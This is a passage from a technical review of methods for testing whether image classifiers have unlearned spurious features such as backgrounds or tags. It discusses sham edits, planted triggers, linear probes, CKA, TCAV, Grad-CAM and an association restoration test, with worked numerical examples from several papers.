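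Once a classifier has unlearned a spurious feature, its errors should depend on the object and not on whether the feature is present. If the feature is a tag, for example, tagged and untagged boats should be mistaken for the same things, perhaps surfboards or floating docks. If the edited classifier confuses untagged boats with surfboards but tagged boats with buses, the tag still affects its predictions, even if accuracy is the same for both. This check requires more than two classes, so it doesn't work on Waterbirds, where every misclassified waterbird is labeled a landbird.

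### Damage close to the forget set

Damage to the remaining classes is a predictable side effect of forgetting algorithms. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) deleted the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits by gradient ascent and by random labelling. Compared with a retrained network, the classifier lost more accuracy on digits that were closer to 9 in representation space. Averaging accuracy over all digits would partly hide this pattern.

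They derive the effect for linear regression, where gradient ascent forgets a single example *x*<sub>f</sub>. For a retained example *x*<sub>q</sub>, the expected squared error exceeds that of the retrained model by approximately

*c* · *σ*² · (*x*<sub>q</sub> · *x*<sub>f</sub>)²

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the data and *c* does not depend on *x*<sub>q</sub>. If all vectors have length 1, an example with a cosine of 0.9 to the forgotten one suffers nine times as much excess error as an example with a cosine of 0.3.

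In the boat example, suppose *h* has one entry for the tag and one for the shape of a boat, and the forget set contains tagged boats with *h* = (1, 1). Gradient ascent then subtracts the same amount from both "boat" weights. This lowers the "boat" score of untagged boats, which have the shape, and of other tagged objects, which have the tag. Images with neither feature keep the same score, apart from any change in the constant. This pattern resembles the row for class damage, in which the two middle groups both drop by 16 to 18 points.

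Further training on the retain set may hide the damage. Dolgova and Stich show that, for a logistic model with more parameters than examples, random labelling combined with training on the whole retain set can produce a model that matches a retrained one on every retained example. The two can still differ on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones. Accuracy on the retain set is therefore a poor check, and accuracy on test images of untagged boats is a better one.

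They trace the problem to the random labels, which conflict with what a retrained network would predict. They instead train a small network on the retained images nearest to the forget set and use its predictions as the new labels. On CIFAR-100, this brought the edited network substantially closer to a retrained one, especially for images near the forget set. But the method still aims to imitate retraining without certain images, and the forget sets for Waterbirds showed that such retraining need not break a link with the background.

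### Sham edits, edit strengths and repeated runs

A sham edit has the same form and size as the real edit but acts on something irrelevant, so it shows how much change an edit would cause even if it did not affect its target. Suppose the real edit lowers accuracy on tagged boats from 98% to 80%, and sham edits lower it to 85% on average. Then 13 of the 18 points lost probably have nothing to do with the tag. If the sham edits also leave the effect of the tag near 38 points while the real edit reduces it to 2, that reduction is specific to the real edit.

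The right sham depends on the method. For a method that changes one weight, the sham can change a randomly chosen neuron's weight by the same amount. For projection, a fairer sham removes the direction for an irrelevant visible feature that varies about as much as the tag, such as the picture's brightness, rather than a random direction. In a representation with 2,048 entries, a random direction's cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.02, so removing it changes almost nothing.

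For a forgetting algorithm, a sham that forgets as many images of another class as the real edit forgets of boats would show how much the algorithm damages a class when the tag is not involved. This would be more informative than forgetting the same number of randomly chosen boats, because nine in ten of them would have the tag, making the sham almost identical to the real edit.

Testing several edit strengths helps distinguish removal from reversal. As a well-aimed edit gets stronger, the tag's effect should shrink steadily to zero. If the method can overshoot, the effect then becomes negative. If the edit instead damages the boat class, accuracy on boats keeps falling while the tag's effect persists until the classifier hardly ever predicts "boat".

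Hakemi and colleagues ran such a series on MetaShift. Accuracy rose for both cats and dogs up to a neutralisation rate of about 0.01, which they take as evidence that the edit does more than trade accuracy on one class for accuracy on the other. But they selected a rate of 0.0199, about twice as high. The nearly equal accuracies at that rate may therefore come partly from such a trade.

Repeated runs with different random seeds show whether an effect is systematic. Each run should train a new original classifier before repeating the edit, because another network may encode the tag in different neurons. Each run's results need to be reported separately. If the tag adds 15 points in one run and subtracts 15 in the next, the average effect is zero, which looks like removal even though the tag still affected both classifiers.

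### Planting a fault with a known cause

Removal is easier to recognise when researchers have put the unwanted behaviour into the network themselves. In the interclass confusion test by Goel and colleagues, researchers swap the labels of some training images between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Kurmanji and colleagues did this when they tested SCRUB. The mislabelled images are the forget set, and the test measures how often the edited network still confuses the two classes.

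A method that only damages the network cannot pass this test, because successful forgetting should raise accuracy. In an extreme case with two classes, half the images in each class have the wrong label, so the labels contain no information and the network does no better than chance on new images. A network retrained without the mislabelled images can learn the task from the rest. Goel and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method may need to learn as well as erase.

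The ordinary error counts every mistake, while the targeted error counts only cats mislabeled as dogs and dogs mislabeled as cats. The targeted error isolates the planted confusion, but both figures are necessary because a ruined network can also have a low targeted error. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has a targeted error of only 10%, but an ordinary error of 90%.

The test also exposed a weakness of methods that change only the last layer. Goel and colleagues mislabelled 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, then retrained varying numbers of a 110-layer network's final layers on the correctly labelled images, averaging the results over three runs. Retraining the last layer alone seemed to be enough in a separate test that deleted a whole class, but in the confusion test it left much of the confusion in place. Retraining more layers removed more of it.

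Any method said to handle arbitrary forget sets must pass this test, but Goel and colleagues stress that passing does not prove complete unlearning. The test also provides little evidence about backgrounds or tags, because swapping a label does not change the image.

A planted trigger is closer to a spurious feature. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) altered some training images by turning 0.3% of each image's pixels white in the bottom right corner, about three pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, and labelled them as class zero. The network learned to assign images with the trigger to class zero. The researchers then gave each unlearning method only some of the altered images, since a developer who discovers such a fault will rarely find every example.

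The main measure is corrected accuracy, the share of images with the trigger that receive their true label. An edit that changes the prediction for a cat image with the trigger from "class zero" to "ship" does not raise this score, because both labels are wrong. A second measure, accuracy on images without the trigger, shows whether the edit has damaged the classifier more generally.

The results depended strongly on the type of fault. With 1% of the training images altered, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the effect of the trigger when given only a tenth of them. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the researchers had identified about 80%, because the remaining ones were enough for the network to learn the trigger again. But SSD lowered accuracy on images without the trigger by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, so it also damaged the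 network more generally. On the interclass confusion test, SSD brought no improvement.

Goel and colleagues explain the difference by how the network stores each fault. For the trigger, a few weights were up to 800 times as important for the forget set as for the retained images, but for the confused classes the ratio stayed below 200. A small mark with one meaning seems to depend on a few specialised weights, which SSD can shrink. A water background is larger and more varied than three white pixels, so a method that removes a trigger may not remove the background.

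With two classes, even high corrected accuracy doesn't show that the network ignores the trigger. The researchers repeated the trigger experiment on PCam, a set of tissue scans labeled by whether they show cancer that has spread. SCRUB, which had done poorly on CIFAR, did well there when given only some of the altered images. It pushes the network away from the wrong label, and with two classes the only other label is the right one. This could teach the network to treat the trigger as evidence against class zero. One could check for this by adding the trigger to images that really belong to class zero and seeing whether accuracy on them falls.

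The way settings are chosen can also favour damage to the model. Goel and colleagues chose them by averaging accuracy on validation images with the share of identified images whose predicted class changed. A changed prediction on an identified image raises this average even when the new class is wrong.

### Forgetting the shortcut instead of the class

An edit can also remove the spurious feature unintentionally. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make networks forget an entire class and found signs that the networks had forgotten the shortcut instead. This result, which they call shortcut unlearning, is a failure for their purpose, but it is what someone trying to unlearn a spurious feature would want.

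They trained a ResNet-50 on each of three data sets in which 99.5% of the training images were aligned and 0.5% were conflicting. The data sets were a version of Waterbirds; BAR, which links actions with places; and Biased NICO++, which links animals with settings such as grass or rock. They then applied gradient ascent, which they call NegGrad, to all the images of one class.

The error rose much more on conflicting images of that class than on aligned ones. It later fell sharply on the conflicting images, and Kwon and colleagues report that accuracy on them ended up higher than before the edit. A linear probe also became significantly worse at predicting the spurious feature from the network's representation. The researchers conclude that the network had mainly lost its representation of that feature.

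Neither higher accuracy on conflicting images nor a less accurate background probe is enough alone to show removal. Accuracy on conflicting images would also rise, as it does for the untagged boats, if the model had reversed how it uses the background. General damage to the representation would also make the background probe less accurate. To rule this out, a probe for the class itself would have to stay accurate. Together the two results are stronger evidence, because a probe could still easily read the background after a reversal, and general damage would not normally improve accuracy.

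The figures on new images fit this account less well. On the Waterbirds test set, the network still recognised 23.49% of the forgotten class after gradient ascent. The aligned and conflicting images were equally large subgroups, and their accuracies differed by 43.37 points, so they must have been about 45.2% and 1.8%. The paper calls the higher figure worst-group accuracy (WGA) because high accuracy is the bad outcome when the aim is to forget. A network that had forgotten only the shortcut would recognise the birds about equally well on both backgrounds.

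Gradient ascent may have lowered the score for the whole class, which is a simpler explanation for the large gap than the shortcut unlearning that Kwon and colleagues infer from it. Suppose the forgotten class outscores the others by 4 points on aligned images and by 1 point on conflicting ones. Lowering its score by 2 points would leave the aligned images correctly classified and the conflicting ones misclassified, but the background would affect the score as much as before. This would also explain why aligned images are harder to forget. If instead the conflicting images were the subgroup with 45.2%, the background would now count against the class, so the two would still be linked.

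Kwon and colleagues developed CUPID (Causal Unlearning via Pathway Identification and Disentanglement) to make networks forget the class itself. It first measures how much the error on each image rises after a small step in all the weights, in the direction that increases that error. CUPID treats the 5% of images with the largest rise as those the network classifies by core features. For a small step, the rise is roughly proportional to the length of the gradient, so the method mainly selects images that the network fits poorly, much as Just Train Twice does. Since only 0.5% of the images are conflicting, at least 90% of the selected images must be aligned.

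CUPID then uses the selected images to divide the weights into two halves. A weight belongs to the "causal" half if it is large and the error has high curvature around it. CUPID also splits the gradient for the forget set into a part parallel to the average gradient of the selected images and a part perpendicular to it. It applies the parallel part to the causal half and the perpendicular part to the other half.

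On the Waterbirds test set, CUPID reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 6.02%, with a gap of 12.05 points between subgroups, so it still recognised about 12% of one subgroup and none of the other. Its lead over the next best method, DELETE, is small. The published percentages are consistent with subgroups of 166 images. In the subgroup each method recognised better, CUPID still recognised 20 images and DELETE 29. With one class and no reported variation between runs, this nine-image difference could be due to chance.

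The advantage was larger on the other data sets. CUPID recognised 3.75% of the forgotten class on BAR, compared with 30.26% for the next best methods, and on Biased NICO++ it recognised 8.34%, compared with 22.95%. It also had the lowest accuracy on the remaining classes on both data sets, by 2.4 and 1.3 points, so general damage may account for a small part of its lead. It is less clear which step of the method matters, because two rows of the test that adds the steps one at a time give a higher accuracy for the whole forgotten class than for its best subgroup, which is impossible.

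## Do concept-level checks show that the feature is gone?

Accuracy and error patterns come from the classifier's predictions, so they do not show what remains in its representation *h*. Concept-level checks examine *h*, or how a class score depends on it. A probe tests whether *h* still reveals the background. A concept activation vector tests whether the class score changes when *h* moves towards more water. A saliency map shows which parts of an image raise the score.

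### Reading the background from the representation

A linear probe predicts the background from the frozen *h* with one weight for each entry and does not use the original head. A nearest-centre test averages *h* over the images with water to get *μ*<sub>water</sub> and over those with land to get *μ*<sub>land</sub>, then assigns each new image to the background whose centre is closer to its *h*.

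Lu and Ji ran both tests within each class, so the probe had to separate waterbirds on water from waterbirds on land, and likewise for landbirds. They compared the ordinary network with the average of seven others, produced by GroupDRO, JTT, DFR and the four adapted forgetting algorithms.

| Data set | Test | Ordinary training | Average after mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | linear probe | 85.0% | 84.6% |
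| Waterbirds | nearest centre | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | linear probe | 77.6% | 77.4% |
| CelebA | nearest centre | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| SpuCoDogs | linear probe | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| SpuCoDogs | nearest centre | 94.1% | 93.2% |

The spurious feature is about as easy to decode from the model's representations after mitigation as before. This was certain in advance for DFR, which retrains only the head and so leaves those representations unchanged.

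On Waterbirds, the nearest-centre test does better than the linear probe, although its rule is also linear. An image is closer to the water centre when

*h* · (*μ*<sub>water</sub> − *μ*<sub>land</sub>) > (‖*μ*<sub>water</sub>‖² − ‖*μ*<sub>land</sub>‖²) / 2

The linear probe could have learned this rule and scored 89.0%. It probably scored lower because it had few conflicting images to learn from, or because it learned to favour the more common background. A probe's accuracy is therefore a lower limit on how accurately the background can be predicted from *h*.

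The probes' accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. In the SpuCoDogs training set, 95.2% of the dogs of each size are in their usual setting. A probe that always guessed the usual setting would score 95.2% on that mix, the same as the average after mitigation. Lu and Ji don't report the mix of settings among the images used to score the probes. The nearest-centre results are stronger evidence that *h* still encodes the setting, because that rule ignores how common each setting is. If *h* contained no trace of the setting, the rule would be right about half the time, but it is right 94.1% of the time.

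The comparison with balanced retraining, which Lu and Ji left out of the average, is more important. All their networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they could probably distinguish a lake from a forest before they saw any Waterbirds images. A network that had never linked water with waterbirds might have scored just as high.

### Why a readable feature may be unused

With two classes, the head's prediction depends on only one direction in *h*, but a probe can use any direction. A probe can therefore detect the background easily even if the background doesn't affect the head's prediction.

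Lu and Ji have experimental evidence that a network's use of a spurious feature can change while the feature stays equally readable from the network's representation *h*. They took networks edited by A-NegGrad+, one of their adapted forgetting algorithms, froze every layer below the head, and trained a new head on data that included representations in which they had amplified the spurious feature. On ordinary test images, the shortcut error rate fell from 49.6% to 28.5% on Waterbirds, from 17.4% to 12.3% on CelebA and from 26.8% to 20.6% on SpuCoDogs. Training the new head did not change *h*, so any probe of *h* would have given the same result before and after.

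The new head raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.9% to 52.8%, but lowered it on CelebA from 81.8% to 50.6%. A probe would have missed both changes because it cannot detect edits to the head.

High probe accuracy therefore doesn't mean that association unlearning has failed. Probe results matter more when a method is claimed to have erased the feature from *h*, or when someone plans to train a new head on the same representation, since that head could relearn the association.

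### What probes find after a class is deleted

The largest probe studies examine the deletion of whole classes or samples, not spurious features. They are still useful because they compare the edited network with one trained without the deleted data.

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied several forgetting algorithms to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After deleting one class, they trained a linear probe on images of all ten classes and measured how well it recognised the deleted one. The table shows accuracy on that class.

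| Network | Original or edited head | Linear probe | Nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 93.98% | 94.02% | 93.99% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.35% | 47.06% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.49% | 80.25% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.57% | 93.70% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.79% | 55.30% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.09% | 52.00% |

After random labelling, the classifier never recognised the deleted class, but a new linear classifier on the same representation recognised 92.49% of its images. The same test on a network retrained without the class gave 77.35%, because features learned from the other nine classes are enough to separate much of the tenth. Only the extra 15 points after random labelling suggest that something of the class remained. SCRUB and NegGrad+ did not exceed the retrained network on the linear test, although both were slightly above it on the nearest-centre test.

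On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised a deleted class better in the network retrained without that class (85.2%) than in the original (75.0%), so high probe accuracy can evidently arise without any memory of the class.

Gao and colleagues also show how a head can forget while *h* does not. In a thoroughly trained network, the representations of each class cluster tightly around their mean *μ*, and the head's weights for the class point towards that mean. This pattern is called neural collapse. If the means stay fixed, they prove, forgetting class *k* by gradient ascent with a retain term gives the weights

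*w*<sub>k</sub> = −(1 − *γ*) *μ*<sub>k</sub>, with 0 < *γ* < 1

After unlearning, the head's weights for the deleted class point directly away from that class's features, so its own images get the lowest possible score for it. The images still form an intact cluster in feature space, and a probe finds it easily. When NegGrad+ updated only the head on CIFAR-10, it still cut accuracy on the deleted class to zero and kept 93.08% on the others, compared with 92.85% when it updated the whole network. For a spurious feature, flipping the weights this way would turn water into evidence against "waterbird", and a probe can't distinguish that reversal from removal.

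Their proposed remedy fixes each class's weights at the mean of its representations, so that the head cannot change unless *h* does. They tested it with UNSIR, which trains the network on noise designed to damage the class and then repairs the rest. Probe accuracy on the deleted class fell to 31.16%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 91.79%. The retrained network's probe accuracy was 77.35%, so the edit removed more than the network had learned from the class. The remedy was much weaker with random labels, where the probe still recognised 85.71% of the deleted class and the classifier itself recognised 80.70%.

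### Measuring the excess over retraining

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, build the comparison with retraining into their measure. They define the forgetting gap as

gap = probe accuracy after unlearning − probe accuracy after retraining

The probe has to distinguish the deleted class from all others. The setting is vertical federated learning, in which several parties each hold a different part of every image and send representations of their parts to another party, which holds the labels. The information in these representations is a practical concern because the parties share them.

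Across six data sets, the probe's accuracy on retrained networks ranged from 54% to 83%. On a set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, the Boundary Unlearning method reduced the classifier's accuracy on the deleted class to zero, but the probe's accuracy was 94.7%, about 15 points higher than after retraining. Running the method for longer, up to 20 passes, still left a gap of 15.9 points and lowered the classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes to 68.2%.

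A small gap doesn't show that an edit succeeded. On CIFAR-10, 20 passes of Boundary Unlearning reduced the gap to 0.6 points, but the classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes was only 21.8%, and the probe still scored 83.9%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method moves the classifier's decision boundaries without changing the structure of the representation. Another method, which they judge to have destroyed that structure, had a negative gap on the X-rays, with the probe scoring 9.4 points lower than after retraining. Its accuracy on the remaining classes was only 34.3%.

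Yu and colleagues also deleted random samples of 5% or 10% of the images and trained a probe to pick them out. It scored about 50% for every method, including simple fine-tuning on the remaining data. The probe couldn't distinguish any of the methods from retraining, so its failure isn't evidence that the samples' influence was gone. The corresponding check for a background probe is to run it on the unedited network first. If it fails there too, its failure after the edit doesn't show that the edit removed the background feature.

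### Comparing whole representations

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, compare representations without training a probe. They deleted 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50 and measured how similar the result was to the original and retrained networks. Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version, for the centred representations *X* and *Y* that two networks give the same images, is

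CKA = ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖² / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ · ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Every edited network was more similar to the original than to the retrained one. The method with the best result on predictions alone had 0.9% accuracy on the deleted classes, which is close to perfect forgetting. Another method, pseudo-labelling, gives each deleted image the label of the most likely remaining class, and it left 1.0% accuracy on the deleted classes. Its CKA with the retrained network was 0.916 on pictures of household and office objects, but the original network's was already 0.898, so the edit closed less than a fifth of the gap. Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn had CKA values below 0.1 because they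 destroyed the representation, and their accuracy on the remaining classes was below 20%.

The edited network resembles the original partly because the edit starts from the original. Two networks trained separately on the same images also differ, and the retrained network has a perfect score only because it is compared with itself. The CKA between two retrained networks would show how close an ideal method could come to the retrained network.

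CKA is also too broad a measure to test whether a single spurious feature is gone. Suppose *h* varies equally along ten independent directions, including one for water and one for the shape of the bird. Removing the water direction entirely gives a CKA of √0.9, or about 0.95, with the original *h*, and so does removing the shape direction while keeping the water.

### What else a probe might be reading

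A probe trained to detect water may detect waterbirds instead. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this can happen even when the representation encodes water perfectly. The paper studies text classifiers, but its proof concerns representations in general.

Let *h* again have one entry for water and one for the shape of a waterbird, with waterbirds on water at (1, 1) and landbirds on land at (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first entry separates the backgrounds perfectly, and each point lies at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both entries equally is just as accurate, and the distance grows to √2. Max-margin training therefore puts half the weight on the bird. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe still puts weight on the bird when some images have mismatched birds and backgrounds, if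 the bird separates the backgrounds among the images closest to the boundary of a water-only probe.

So a probe can still detect the background after a perfect edit. If someone erased every trace of water from *h* and kept the birds, a probe could still identify the background of 95% of the Waterbirds training images from the bird alone. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar effect in a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words were the spurious feature. They trained the classifier to hide those words from a probe, and the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level that the correlation between negation and contradiction would produce. The classifier still did worse on the groups where negation was misleading, so reaching that level did not prove that the negation words were gone.

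The remedy is to train and test the probe within one class, so it can't use class information to predict the feature. In Lu and Ji's experiment, the linear probe scored 89.3% on Waterbirds across both classes and 85.0% within a class, so information about the bird may have added a few points to the first score. Even within a class, the feature can correlate with other attributes. For example, if big dogs photographed outdoors are more often huskies, a probe for the setting could rely on the breed.

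A fall in probe accuracy is ambiguous in the same way, because damage to the bird features would also lower the accuracy of a background probe that partly relies on them. The fall that Kwon and colleagues reported after gradient ascent is therefore better evidence if they trained their probe within a class.

Another control is to retrain the probe on shuffled background labels. A linear probe with 2,048 weights and a constant can usually fit any labelling of up to 2,049 images, and the training set has only 1,113 waterbirds, so perfect accuracy on the probe's own training images would mean little. On new images, the accuracy of the probe trained on shuffled labels is a baseline for guessing with the given mix of backgrounds. For the SpuCoDogs training mix, that baseline would be about 95%.

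These checks can also make the opposite error and miss a feature that is present. Suppose two entries of *h* are each 1 or −1, and water is present whenever they are equal. Both centres then lie at (0, 0), so the nearest-centre test does no better than chance, and no linear probe can exceed 75%. A classifier that multiplies the two entries gets every image right. The head could also use this encoding. For example, if it predicts "waterbird" only when both entries are 1, every image it labels that way shows water. Yu and colleagues therefore treat a linear probe as a lower bound and suggest non-linear probes to detect what it misses.

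Some researchers try to test whether a classifier uses a feature by removing the direction a probe found for it and checking whether the classifier gets worse. Kumar and colleagues tried this on classifiers trained only on examples with the same value of the spurious feature, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Accuracy still fell as they repeated the removal, because the probe's directions also contained information about the class. In the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance whenever the feature and the class were correlated in the probe's data. Running the test first on a classifier trained this way would reveal the false alarm.

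### Does more water raise the class score?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures use more directly, because it keeps the original head. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a set of pictures that show the concept, such as lakes, and a set of random pictures. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets in one layer of the network. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give the concept direction *v*. The sensitivity of the class score *s* for image *x* is then the directional derivative

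*S*(*x*) = lim<sub>*ε*→0</sub> [*s*(*h* + *εv*) − *s*(*h*)] / *ε* = ∇*s* · *v*

where *h* is here the representation in the chosen layer. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV = (images of the class with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (all images of the class)

Suppose a network computes the "waterbird" score from an earlier layer as *s* = water · (2 − shape) + 3 · shape. The derivative of the score with respect to water is 2 − shape, so water raises the score most when the bird is hard to make out. For four waterbirds with shape values of 1, 1, 1.5 and 3, the derivatives are 1, 1, 0.5 and −1. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

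If an edit divides the effect of water by 100, the derivatives shrink to 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and −0.01, but the TCAV score is still 0.75 because it counts only their signs. An almost complete removal would therefore get the same score as no removal. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that includes the size of the derivatives. For checking an edit, the average derivative before and after is more informative than the TCAV score.

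A linear head makes the problem worse in the last layer, because the derivative is *w* · *v* for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The score is 1 whether the weight for water is 2 or 0.02. A score of 0 could mean that water has no effect or that it lowers the class's score. With two classes, TCAV should also use the derivative of the difference between their scores, because water that raises both by the same amount does not affect the prediction.

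TCAV is not an independent test if it uses the same direction as the edit. Dreyer and colleagues' RR-ClArC trains the network to make (∇*s* · *v*)² small, so low sensitivity along that *v* shows only that the training worked. A direction estimated from other images would be a harder test. Even then, the derivative measures only the effect of small changes, whereas Lu and Ji's restoration test amplifies the feature by a large amount.

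### Choosing the layer and the concept images

Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even if both are random. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This test eliminated some directions for "dotted" that had given a high score for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The test can show that an effect has a consistent sign, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

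The result of a concept-level check also depends on the layer tested. In GoogLeNet, stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while the link between ping-pong balls and people of a particular race grew stronger towards the output. If an edit changed only the head, a low score in one early layer, without results from later layers, would be weak evidence that the feature is gone.

A direction learned from concept pictures can also capture other features in those pictures. When the researchers ranked pictures of stripes along a direction learned from pictures of CEOs, pinstripes came first, probably because the direction had captured suits and ties. A direction learned from lakes might likewise include sky or boats. Ranking other pictures along the direction is a quick way to find such mixtures. Using pictures of lakes and forests without birds avoids the correlation between bird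 and background in the Waterbirds training set.

The best support for TCAV comes from an experiment with a planted spurious feature. The researchers wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to measure how much it depended on them. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. The experiment was a favourable case for TCAV because it had only three classes and the researchers knew the spurious feature in advance.

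### Where the evidence lies in the image

Saliency maps show which parts of an image influence the class score. Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing them, uses the last layer with a spatial layout. In a ResNet-50, that layer usually divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and has 2,048 values for each square. Averaging these values over the squares gives *h*. Grad-CAM multiplies each value by the gradient of the class score, adds up the products in each square and sets negative sums to zero. For this network, the map therefore shows how much each square adds to the class score.

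Setting negative values to zero can hide that an edit has reversed a feature's effect rather than removed it. If the squares with the bird add 3 points to the "waterbird" score and an edit has made the squares with water subtract 1, the map highlights only the bird, just as it would for a network that ignores water. Keeping the negative values, or mapping the difference between the two class scores, would reveal the remaining effect.

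A map also can't separate features that are in the same place. In CelebA, a bright patch on the hair could mean that the network uses its colour, which defines the class, or its length, which is correlated with gender. Waterbirds suits these maps better because the bird and the background occupy different pixels. But each square in the last layer draws on the surrounding image, so a highlighted square on the bird may contain information about the water next to it.

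Lu and Ji use Grad-CAM to illustrate their restoration test on SpuCoDogs. Amplifying the spurious feature shifted the maps of a network edited by A-SalUn towards the background, while those of a GroupDRO network stayed mostly on the dog. The maps cover only a few selected images. The share of positive evidence that falls on the background, averaged over all test images, would measure this shift.

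People can also misread the maps. In the caption experiment, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues showed 50 people maps from two saliency methods and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their answers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as people who were right. The researchers also cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others, in which saliency maps from networks with random weights resembled those from a trained network. If randomising the edited network's weights barely changes its map, the map is weak evidence of what the network learned.

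Finding a feature that nobody has named is even harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on known artefacts and tested whether explanations would reveal this to a user who did not know what to look for. They tested feature attribution (including saliency maps), concept activation and a ranking of the most influential training images. All three were ineffective, especially when the artefact was a blurred background, which is hard to see. Feature attribution also wrongly indicated that some networks relied on artefacts they did not use. The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, claiming that some explanations "May be Effective" for this purpose. The paper proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on the task.

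Someone who edits a Waterbirds classifier already knows to look at the background. But the edit may make the network rely on a different spurious feature that they don't know to look for, such as the outline left by cutting the bird out and pasting it onto a new scene. If the map then shifts from the water to the bird's edge, the edit could look successful. To check how often the maps falsely indicate a spurious feature or miss one, a researcher can draw them for two control networks, one trained with a planted artefact and one without it.

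## Can the removed association be brought back?

An edited classifier may make fewer shortcut errors only because its head gives the background less weight. The errors could then return whenever the background signal in *h* is strong enough. The Association Restoration Test (ART) of Lu and Ji checks for this by amplifying the spurious feature in *h* and passing the result to the classifier's own head, with no further training.

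### Find, gate and restore

ART needs images labeled for both the class and the feature. Lu and Ji hold out part of the training set for this purpose and keep separate test images for the final result.

The first step finds a direction for the feature within each class *c*. ART subtracts the class average *μ*<sub>c</sub> from every *h*, then removes part of what lies along the label direction, which runs from one class average to the other:

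*h̃* = (*I* − *ρP*)(*h* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)

*P* projects onto the label direction, and *ρ* is the share removed, which is one half by default. The association direction *u*<sub>c</sub> is the average *h̃* of images with the feature minus the average of images without it, scaled to length 1. For waterbirds, this direction points from land backgrounds to water backgrounds.

The second step, the gate, discards weakly supported directions. ART projects the images onto *u*<sub>c</sub> and computes

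*T*<sub>c</sub> = |*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>| / √((*v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>0</sub>) / 2)

where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the projections with the feature (1) and without it (0). ART keeps the direction only if *T*<sub>c</sub> is above 0.5 and each side has at least 20 images. Otherwise it leaves that class unchanged.

The last step moves each test image along the direction for its true class:

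*h*′ = *h* + *β* (*u*<sub>c</sub> · (*h* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)) *u*<sub>c</sub>

With the default *β* = 2, this triples the image's distance from the class average along *u*<sub>c</sub>. The original head then classifies *h*′.

Suppose *h* has one entry for the background (1 for water, −1 for land) and one for shape (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird), and *u*<sub>c</sub> is (1, 0). If 95% of the waterbirds used to compute *μ*<sub>c</sub> are on water, their average background entry is 0.9. The entry for a waterbird on land is 1.9 below that average, so ART lowers it by 3.8, from −1 to −4.8. The entry for a waterbird on water only rises from 1 to 1.2. If the held-out images have the same mix as the training images, the test therefore changes an image much more when its background conflicts with its class.

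Now suppose the waterbird score exceeds the landbird score by 0.5 · background + 2 · shape. For the waterbird on land, this difference is 1.5 before amplification, so the head classifies it correctly. After amplification the difference is −0.4, and the head classifies it as a landbird. With a background weight of 0.1, the difference after amplification would be about 1.5.

For the network edited by A-NegGrad+ on Waterbirds, amplification lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.9% to 10.7% and raised the shortcut error rate from 49.6% to 86.5%. General damage is unlikely to explain the higher error rate, because random guessing would give about 50% and calling every standard test image a waterbird would give 78%. The unedited network reached 89.1% under the same treatment, so the edited head responded to a strong background signal almost as much as the unedited one.

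### What happens along other directions

Lu and Ji repeated the procedure with random directions and with directions computed from shuffled feature labels. Random directions changed worst-group accuracy by 0.2 points or less on average, and shuffled labels cost between 0.3 points on SpuCoDogs and 1.2 on CelebA. The largest drop for any single method was 3.2 points. (The averages for ART itself match the individual results only if JTT is left out, so they seem to cover six methods.)

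These controls show that not every change to *h* does the same harm, but a random direction is a weak control here, as it is for projection. ART moves an image in proportion to the image's existing component along the direction, and that component is tiny when the direction is random.

A comparison with two meaningful directions is more informative. Each cell gives the average fall in worst-group accuracy, then the average rise in the shortcut error rate, both in percentage points.

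| Direction | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
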